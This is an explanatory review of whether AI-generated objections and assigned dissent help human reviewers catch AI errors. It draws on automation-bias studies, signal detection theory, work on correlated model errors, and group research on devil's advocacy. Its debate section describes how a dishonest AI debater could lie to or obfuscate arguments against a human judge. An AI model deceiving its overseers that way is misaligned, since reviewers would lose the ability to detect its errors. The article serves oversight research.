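# Do AI-Generated Counterarguments Help People Catch AI Errors? Assigned Dissent and Human Oversight

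## Reviewing AI output and the idea of assigned dissent

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a person review its output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can accept, reject or correct the output, but reviewers often accept output that is wrong. One proposed remedy is to have a model argue against the output before the reviewer decides. This adapts an older practice in which one member of a group is assigned to object, whether or not they disagree. Psychologists have tested the older practice in many experiments, with mixed results, and researchers have more recently begun to test the AI version.

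European law will soon make such checking compulsory in some fields. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, specifically requires that overseers be able to keep in mind the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

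Suppose a manager asks a reviewer in the company's contracts office whether the company may cancel a supply contract on thirty days' notice. A language model answers that it may and cites clause 9. The reviewer can accept the answer, in which case the company sends the notice, or reject it and read the whole contract. Clause 9 exists and mentions thirty days, but the reviewer does not know whether clause 22 sets a longer period for contracts in their first year.

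If clause 22 applies and she accepts the answer, she is overrelying on the AI, which means accepting output that is wrong. If the clause does not apply and she rejects the answer, she is underrelying on it, which means rejecting output that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on how people use AI advice and found that 13 measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance. This imbalance matters for any remedy that works by raising doubt, because a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score in a study that measures only overreliance.

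Accepting a wrong answer also does not prove that the AI caused the mistake, since the reviewer might have made it alone. Partly for this reason, participants in 20 of the 22 papers made a decision before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Part of the trouble is that the reviewer reads the AI's answer, "yes, clause 9", before she reads the contract. People tend to give too much weight to the first information they get, a bias psychologists call anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias among 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight in the experts' final estimates as their own earlier judgement.

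Giving advice that much weight is roughly rational when the adviser is competent and independent, and the AI did improve the experts' results overall. The harm came when experts who had been right on their own gave way to wrong advice, which happened at a rate of about 7 percent. Researchers call this automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated suggestion as correct without checking it.

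Rosbach and colleagues also put half the patches under a time limit, and the experts relied more on the AI when it applied. They did not abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes something similar among people who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Under time pressure, participants put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the output was produced. They described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. Sometimes they deliberately checked less because they thought the stakes were low or had confidence in the AI. At other times they did not notice that they had stopped checking. Unprompted objections are perhaps most likely to help reviewers in that position.

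Fluent explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. A language model can justify wrong answers as confidently and articulately as right ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half the answers were deliberately wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted about 61 percent of the right ones and 53 percent of the wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75 percent and 58 percent.

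In the study by Palod and colleagues, such explanations made people more likely to accept answers, mostly when the answers were right. The paper concludes that explanations raise acceptance regardless of whether the answer is correct, but its evidence on wrong answers is thin. Each condition had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the rise on wrong answers comes to about five judgements in a hundred, which is too few to rely on. People were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had explanations. Their overall accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 54 percent without explanations and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

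*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports the same asymmetry on 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy well above what they achieved unaided on the questions it got right, but produced no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. The asymmetry did not appear when people instead answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers, which is consistent with anchoring being part of the cause.

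*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested interface steps that push people to think before they accept an AI's plan and draft. Participants generally judged the two error-free tasks more accurately than the three with planted errors. Five tasks is a small sample, and the flawed ones may have been harder to judge, but the result fits the familiar pattern of people missing errors in AI output.

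### Assigned and genuine dissent

Suppose a colleague tells the contracts reviewer that clause 22 might override clause 9. If the colleague read the contract and concluded that the model was wrong, this is genuine dissent, an objection someone makes because they reached a different conclusion. If a manager told the colleague to find something wrong with the answer, it is assigned dissent, an objection someone makes because they were instructed to, whatever they believe and whether or not the answer is wrong. The wording might be the same in both cases. But if the model's answer had been plainly correct, the genuine dissenter would probably have kept quiet and the assigned one would have found something else to say.

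One form of assigned dissent is devil's advocacy, in which one member is assigned to criticise the option the group favours. Another is dialectical inquiry, in which the group hears a plan and then a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. In the contracts office, one person would make the case for cancelling now and another would set out what to do if the thirty-day period did not apply. In a related technique called consider-the-opposite, which needs no second person, the decision-maker is told to think of reasons why their current judgement might be wrong.

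The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church, formally called the Promoter of the Faith. Pope Sixtus V established the post in 1587 for a canon lawyer who argued against each candidate for sainthood. He looked for flaws in the candidate's character and gaps in the evidence, and contended that the reported miracles were fraudulent, while a "God's advocate" argued in favour. Pope John Paul II reduced the role in 1983. The best-known modern argument for appointing a devil's advocate comes from the Yale psychologist Irving Janis. His book *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) traced disasters such as the failed American invasion of Cuba in 1961 to groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. People keep their doubts to themselves, and the others take their silence for consent. Among other precautions, Janis advised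 groups to appoint a different member as devil's advocate at each meeting.

A lone reviewer has no group to please, so groupthink cannot explain why she accepts the model's answer. But like the committees Janis studied, she has nobody arguing against the first option. An assigned objector supplies that argument, although experiments on groups have often found that assigned objectors sway others less than people who really disagree.

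### Four outcomes and two measures

Any single review ends in one of four ways.

| | Reviewer rejects the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Error caught (hit) | Error missed (overreliance) |
| **Output is right** | Right output rejected (false alarm; underreliance) | Right output accepted |

The terms "hit" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions that rest on uncertain evidence. In this case, the signal is an error in the AI's output. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer accepts the remaining wrong outputs at a rate of 1 − H and the remaining right outputs at a rate of 1 − F, so H and F fully describe the reviewer's performance.

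The theory pictures the reviewer as feeling some degree of suspicion about every output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap: some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and rejects whatever exceeds it. Two separate things therefore determine the results, namely how far apart wrong and right outputs lie in the reviewer's mind and where the threshold sits. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas for both:

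d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a normal score, which is a position on the bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 percent has a score of 0, 84 percent a score of about 1, and 16 percent a score of about −1. The statistic d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the normal score of the hit rate minus the normal score of the false-alarm rate. It measures discrimination, or how well the reviewer separates wrong output from right. A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell them apart, and a higher d' means better discrimination.

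The criterion, c, is the average of the two normal scores with the sign reversed. It measures how readily the reviewer calls output wrong, separately from how well they can tell wrong output from right. A c of 0 means the reviewer leans neither way, a negative c means they tend to reject output, and a positive c means they tend to accept it. The two measures are fully separate only if the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. Otherwise, d' will change somewhat as the reviewer's threshold for rejecting output moves.

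Percent correct is a simpler measure, but it mixes a reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with their readiness to accept an answer. A reviewer who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 95 percent and catches no errors. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two imaginary people who have the same sensitivity (d') but score 84 and 74 percent on a memory test because they differ in how readily they say yes.

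The distinction also determines which remedy to try. Quality-control inspectors in factories tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion. The inspectors can still see the faults but have become less willing to call something a fault. Measures that correct this would fail if the inspectors had become worse at telling faulty items from good ones. The same applies to reviewers who miss AI errors. If the contracts reviewer can spot a doubtful answer but approves it anyway, encouraging her to be more suspicious may be enough. If wrong answers look just like right ones to her, she needs new information, such as the existence of clause 22.

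### When the objector is a model

Researchers have already assigned language models to dissent in experiments. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) sorts 113 papers on decision-making with language models into 17 roles that people give the models. In one role, "counterargument", the model usually has to learn the initial decision and then argue for a different one. Eight of the papers used this role, and in one of them a model played devil's advocate against either a group's majority view or another AI's recommendation.

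A model instructed to object, much like the colleague told to find fault, objects because it was told to. Even when an answer about clause 9 is correct, the model will still generate an objection, and it is fluent enough that the objection will often be plausible. If the system does this for every output, a reviewer who knows that has the same reason to discount the objections that committee members have when they know who was assigned to play devil's advocate that week.

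AI counterarguments resemble assigned dissent because the model is instructed to object, so a different design can weaken the resemblance. A second model could answer the contract question without seeing the first answer, and object only if the two answers differ. More generally, a critic that objects only when it judges the output to be wrong is closer to a genuine dissenter, whether or not models have beliefs. Chappidi and colleagues also describe a system that uses an AI to convey a person's genuine dissent. A group member who holds a minority view tells it privately to the AI, which then presents the view to the others as its own.

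Researchers have tried several other arrangements. An AI critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's output. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. In consultancy, which is often compared with debate, one model argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong. Evaluative AI gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one.

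For all of these, an objection can change the reviewer's decisions without changing them in the right cases. Suppose the contracts reviewer handles 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 15 more than she used to once objections start to appear. If 12 of those 15 were wrong, the objections have helped her tell wrong answers from right ones. If only 3 were wrong, she has done about as well as she would have by choosing the extra 15 at random. The company might still accept that trade, because an invalid cancellation could do far more harm than a dozen needless readings of a contract. But it could have got much the same result without counterarguments, by telling her to be stricter.

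## What an objection tells a reviewer about whether the AI is wrong

A counterargument can help a reviewer tell wrong outputs from right ones in two ways. The presence of an objection may itself be a sign of error, and its content may help the reviewer find a mistake she would otherwise have missed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a size on both effects. It is simplest when written with odds:

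odds of error after the evidence = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the output is wrong, divided by how often it appears when the output is right. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of an error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 doubles them.

If an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, then before anyone objects, a given output has a 5 percent probability of being wrong. The odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19.

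### Always-on and selective objection

An always-on objector produces a counterargument for every output, including all 50 wrong ones and all 950 right ones, so the likelihood ratio of an objection is 1. A reviewer who learns only that there is an objection should still put the chance of error at 5 percent, because 95 percent of the objections are to correct outputs.

A selective critic objects only to outputs it judges wrong. Suppose it reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and flags 70 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. It then raises 35 correct flags and 95 false ones. The likelihood ratio is 7, but only 27 percent of the flagged outputs are wrong, because right outputs are so much more common. If 20 percent of the outputs were wrong, as in the contracts office, 64 percent of the same critic's flags would be correct.

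A reviewer also learns something when the selective critic does not object, because only 15 of the 870 outputs it leaves unflagged (1.7 percent) are wrong. An always-on objector objects to every output, so it cannot provide this information. But a reviewer who stops reading unflagged outputs will miss all 15 errors, whereas an always-on objector would have given her an argument against each one. This is the always-on objector's main advantage, and it depends entirely on whether she can tell a good argument from a bad one.

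### What the objection says

Suppose reviewers find the always-on objector's argument convincing for 60 percent of wrong outputs and 30 percent of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers will find the objections convincing for 30 wrong outputs and 285 right ones. A convinced reviewer should therefore raise her estimate of the chance of error from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. If the objection doesn't convince her, she should lower it to about 2.9 percent.

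A reviewer who rejected exactly the outputs whose objections convinced her would have a discrimination score (d') of about 0.8. If she ignored the arguments and rejected exactly the outputs that the selective critic flagged, her d' would be about 1.8.

Whether a rise to 9.5 percent should change her decision depends on how much a missed error costs compared with reading the whole contract. This calculation assumes that a full reading always reveals the error. Without objections, she should read the contract if a missed error would cost more than 20 times as much as the reading. A convincing objection lowers that threshold to 10.5, and an unconvincing one raises it to about 34. The objections can therefore change her decision only if the cost ratio is between those two figures. Below that range she should accept every answer, and above it she should read every contract. The selective critic's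 flags can change her decision over a much wider range, from 3.7 to 58 times.

A critic that flags answers selectively and explains its objections gives the reviewer evidence through both the flag and the explanation. If its explanations had the same ratio of 2, a convincing flag would have a ratio of 14, and the chance of error would be 42 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the critic and the reviewer make mistakes independently. If a correct answer looks odd enough for the critic to flag it, the objection is also likely to be convincing.

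An argument from an assigned objector deserves some weight, although some people would give it none. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer truthfully says that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. But the arguer can leave out signs that the box has no diamond, so a buyer who cannot inspect it has to allow for what may be missing. A reply, *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that for many false claims, an ordinary arguer could not find a convincing argument. Finding one is therefore some evidence that the claim is true, which is what a ratio of 2 expresses.

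The ratio also depends on how skilled the arguer is. If a more eloquent model wrote convincing objections to 90 percent of wrong outputs and 85 percent of right ones, a convincing objection would raise the probability of error only from 5 to 5.3 percent, which would barely help a reviewer.

In *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from their 2015 book on group decisions, Sunstein and Hastie say that groups discount a devil's advocate's arguments when they know the challenge is insincere. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer should ignore only the fact that an assigned objector objected, not the evidence in the objection. Whether clause 22 sets a longer notice period, for example, doesn't depend on who brought it up.

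### What genuine dissent could mean for a model

With people, the usual remedy is to find someone who really disagrees. It is less obvious what that would mean for a language model.

An objection could mean that the model sincerely believes the output is wrong. Whether models have beliefs is disputed, but the reviewer does not need to settle it. A colleague's sincerity is useful because a competent colleague's beliefs tend to follow the evidence. A colleague who sincerely believed every answer was wrong would be no more informative than one whose manager told them to attack every answer.

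A model may also object without being prompted to. For example, a model asked to summarise the contract might add that the answer about clause 9 looks mistaken. This objection may well be informative, but it may also reflect a trained habit of adding caveats, which could be just as common when the answer is right. The likelihood ratio is unknown until the company counts how often the model objects unprompted to outputs already known to be right and to outputs already known to be wrong.

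Or it could mean that a second model answered the same question without seeing the first answer and reached a different one. This disagreement is informative because, if the question has only one right answer, at least one of the models is wrong. Suppose the question is a yes-or-no one and each model is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the other. They will disagree on 95 of the 1,000 outputs, and the first model will be wrong in half of those cases, so disagreement raises the chance that the first model's answer is wrong from 5 percent to 50 percent.

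Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a version that needs less computation because the second model does not write an answer. Instead, the researchers measured how improbable each word of the first model's answer was according to the second model. Given a randomly chosen wrong answer and right answer from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this signal marked the wrong one as more suspect 73 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the first model's own uncertainty and 50 percent for guessing. A model's own uncertainty is little help when the model is confidently wrong, and those are the errors a reviewer is most likely to accept. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

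### When two models make the same mistake

The figure of 95 disagreements assumed that the models err independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for when they do not:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A ρ of 0 means that one model's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's. With equal error rates, a ρ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. For two models that are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the formula gives these results:

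| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Wrong outputs the second model disputes (of 50) | Right outputs the second model disputes (of 950) | Chance that an undisputed output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 36 | 36 | 1.5% |
| 0.56 | 21 | 21 | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 4.6% |

In every row, a disputed output has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. Shared errors make disagreement rarer and agreement less reassuring, but they do not make a disagreement weaker evidence of an error, at least between equally accurate models. At a correlation of 0.9, an output that both models agree on is almost as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), drawing on practice, likewise describes agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is correct and disagreement as strong evidence that it is worth checking.

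The row for an error correlation of 0.56 is realistic for leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

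Asking the same model again is worse than asking a different one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. These are correlations between the sizes of errors, so they can't be used directly in the table, but they show that a second answer from the same model adds little independent information.

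The evidence is mixed on whether using another company's model as the checker helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family often beat self-checking, and that stronger models were worse at checking their own work but better at checking other families' work. Once the checker is a different model, though, its family seems to matter much less. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another family did not share fewer errors with the judge, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

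Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 openly available models and found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal activity.

One reason is that models seem to make more similar errors as they become more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found this pattern even among models from different companies with different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that models grading other models' answers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. A critic that sees the first answer is therefore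 liable to accept errors it would have made itself.

A weaker model's errors are more independent of a leading model's, but it makes more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of small open ones, which were right about 66 percent of the time. With roughly those figures, the formula implies that if a leading judge makes 80 errors in 1,000 judgements, a small model would dispute about 44 of them and another leading judge about 32. But the small model would also dispute about 300 of the correct judgements, compared with about 32 for the other leading judge, so the reviewer would face many more false alarms in order to catch a few more errors.

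Two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer, even when a question has several possible answers and they could disagree. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, Kim and colleagues found that two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 33 percent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87 percent. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of those legal questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. Taking the majority answer discarded dissent that a reviewer could have followed up, although she would first have had to work out which dissenter to believe.

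Adding more models does not remove the errors they all share, and none of them would object to those errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3 percent of one set of questions, about 30 times the rate predicted by a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations.

A person may be a more independent source of dissent than another AI model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, including the now-old GPT-4o. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures compare models with other models and people with other people, so they do not show how often a particular reviewer would share a model's mistakes.

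### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

If independent models share so many errors, much depends on the content of objections and on whether they convince people mainly when the output is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the best-known argument that they might. It proposes training AI systems on a game in which two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge, who picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both agents is to be honest.

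An example adapted from their paper shows why it might be. Alice states how many prime numbers there are among the first million or so whole numbers, and the judge cannot count them. Bob knows that her total is wrong. Alice has to give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and since they must add up to her false total, at least one of them is false too. Bob points to it, and she has to split that half in the same way, so she needs another false total each round while he only has to identify it. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

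Something similar can happen with ordinary work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI objecting to another's code. The argument narrows from what a function returns to how a library behaves, and then to which version is installed. A person who could never have reviewed the whole program can look up the version number, just as the reviewer in the contracts office can look up clause 22.

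Irving and colleagues said whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question. Their experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. But the liar could only choose misleading pixels, not invent them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the claim holds when statements are harder to check.

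Even if the claim is true, it does not support always-on objection. In the game, the agents choose what to argue and may both defend the same answer, but an always-on objector has to argue for something false when the output is correct, so its objection is the lie. The game also lets the other side respond. If the reviewer decides straight after reading the always-on objector's lie, nobody has refuted it. Letting the first model reply would bring the procedure closer to the one Irving and colleagues had in mind.

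Letting the critic choose its side is another way to do so. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and the critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two, so the study cannot show which one matters more.

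The case is harder when the reviewer cannot check the refutation. Say the critic argues that clause 22 overrides clause 9, and the first model replies that courts read such clauses narrowly. Unless the reviewer knows the case law, she cannot tell which model is right. Irving and colleagues raise the same worry about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the agents disagree over a lemma whose terms the judge has never seen. They hope the argument would narrow to a single step of plain logic, but they do not assume people would judge that step well. They also note that a judge who already believes the false answer may not give it up, and that a stronger agent may tell lies that a weaker one cannot refute.

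Sometimes the honest side cannot produce a refutation. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many difficult parts that the opponent knows one of them is wrong but cannot find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in debates between people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent instead assigns a probability to each part, and the debater making the claim must show that one of those probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the claim fails. They proved that an honest opponent can then win on average without much more computation than the dishonest side uses. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would change if the probabilities shifted slightly, which would be underreliance if a reviewer did the same with an AI's advice.

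When a reviewer cannot check an objection, how convincing she finds it depends mostly on how well it is written, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. The ratio could even fall below 1. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found signs that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones when similar judges deliberate together, though not when the judges are diverse. If the ratio were below 1, a convincing objection would be a reason to trust the output more, but the reviewer could not know this unless someone had measured how often the objections convince people when the output is right.

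## Group experiments comparing assigned and genuine dissent

Research on structured disagreement in groups goes back to 1969, when the management scholar Richard Mason published a study of dialectical inquiry. Over the following decades, business researchers mostly found that an assigned critic improved a group's decisions. Social psychologists later found that assigned critics helped groups much less than people who really disagreed. These findings are compatible because the business researchers mostly compared an assigned critic with no critic, while the psychologists compared an assigned critic with a genuine dissenter.

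### Assigned critics compared with no critic

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known of the older experiments in 1986. Groups analysed a business case and recommended a strategy. Some used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest used consensus, discussing the problem until they agreed. Judges rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups that used either form of structured disagreement scored higher than the consensus groups on both, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

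*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied upwardly mobile middle managers and again found that groups with structured disagreement made better decisions than consensus groups. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offered an explanation by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better than their members' average, so the procedures seem to have helped them use abilities that some members already had. A lone reviewer would not get this benefit, because they have no colleagues to draw on.

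Studies of individuals are closer to the reviewer's situation. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined the results of earlier experiments on both techniques. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, it found that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. The usual comparison in this research is the "expert approach", in which the decision-maker receives a recommendation without a critique. A reviewer who reads only an AI's answer is in much the same position.

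In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers and a leader with a stake in the outcome. The results also depended on whether people actively took part in the argument. The managers were more realistic subjects, but a case study of a company that used dialectical inquiry cannot show what the company would have decided without it.

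*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups given a devil's advocate's critique considered more solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. This result fits the experimental pattern.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which technique is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. The finding about assumptions is the opposite of the 1986 result.

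Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game in place of the written case. Groups using dialectical inquiry budgeted more for plant and research than the other groups did. Participants were more satisfied with both forms of structured disagreement than with consensus, the opposite of what Schweiger and his colleagues had found. The study was very small, with four groups of students and two groups of managers in each condition. Chanin and Simko chose a game partly because they distrusted judges' subjective ratings. But they did not measure profits, so the study cannot show whether the larger budgets were better decisions.

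An earlier experiment by Fjermestad, *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), studied groups working together online. Members who used dialectical inquiry thought they had gone deeper into the problem than members of consensus groups did, but their decisions were no more effective. Similarly, a reviewer who says that an AI's objections made her think harder may not have made a better decision because of them.

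### The critic's tone

The wording of a critique also matters. In *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995), Valacich and Schwenk compared a calm, objective devil's advocate with an emotional, "carping" one. Both critiques were consulting reports on paper, as was common in this research. Participants worked alone, in face-to-face groups or in groups connected by computer.

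People who read the objective critique made better decisions than people who read the carping one. Face-to-face groups with a carping critic considered the fewest alternatives and reached the poorest solutions, yet they agreed in the fewest rounds of voting. Perhaps they united against a hostile outsider, although the experiment does not establish this. The result is a reason not to assume that a fast decision means an objection has clarified the issue.

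An AI's objection is more like a consulting report than an objection from a colleague at the table, because the reader cannot win over the report's author or see how strongly the author believes it. Individuals also considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups did, which is mildly encouraging for a reviewer working alone. But comparing two critics shows only which is better, not whether a carping critic is worse than none.

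### The same arguments, requested and volunteered

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, scripted the arguments when comparing genuine and assigned dissenters. This ruled out the possibility that genuine dissenters influence a group more simply because people argue better for what they believe. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*.

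In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight options that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000, as Nemeth expected from an earlier test of the case.

The researchers had written all the messages in advance. Each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. In the first condition, the remaining person, B, agreed as well. In the second, B argued for high compensation as his own opinion. In the third, B made the same arguments, but participants knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

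Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated people's own thoughts from those that repeated the messages or the case material, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced the genuine dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave the two sides balanced attention. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, which psychologists call bolstering. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown, 2001) also reports that the genuine dissenter changed people's attitudes more.

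Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate has the opposite of its intended effect, because people end up convincing themselves that they were right all along. Her comparison shows only that people bolstered their views more with a devil's advocate than with a genuine dissenter. To show that the advocate made people more entrenched, she would also need to show that they bolstered their views more than people who heard no objection.

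There was also no correct sum for the participants to find, so although those who faced the genuine dissenter thought more evenly about the case, nobody can say whether they got closer to the truth. Nemeth argues that dissent is valuable even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes other people think more broadly. This may well be true of a committee looking for ideas, but the advantage is less clear in the contracts office. A colleague who sincerely but wrongly believed that clause 22 applied could lead the reviewer to weigh arguments for and against a correct answer and sometimes reject it.

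The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a more believable devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member was the experimenters' accomplice, who typed the same scripted comments in every condition with a dissenter. In one condition, she disagreed with the others without being assigned to. In three more, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real view, knew she privately agreed with them, or knew she believed what she was arguing. Everyone then listed as many solutions as they could.

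People produced more solutions only when they faced the genuine dissenter, and those solutions were also more creative on a measure that combined quantity and quality. The effects of the three devil's advocates did not differ on any measure, although almost everyone had expected the advocate's real view to matter.

Nemeth was most interested in comparing the genuine dissenter with the advocate who believed her own arguments. In both conditions, the group read the same words from someone they knew to be sincere. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue, and this request apparently removed the benefit of dissent. If the same holds for AI, making an AI critic sound more sincere would help little if the reviewer knew that someone had told it to object.

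Both experiments came from the same laboratory, and neither measured whether people made correct decisions. The lack of a significant difference among the three advocates does not prove they were equally ineffective.

The business experiments also conflict somewhat with Nemeth's account, in which only genuine dissent increased the number of solutions considered. Valacich and Schwenk found that groups considered more solutions with an assigned critique than with the expert approach. One possible reason is that the critiques in the business experiments questioned the assumptions behind a specific recommendation, which may have given readers more new material than B's arguments did. This is a guess, because nobody tested it directly.

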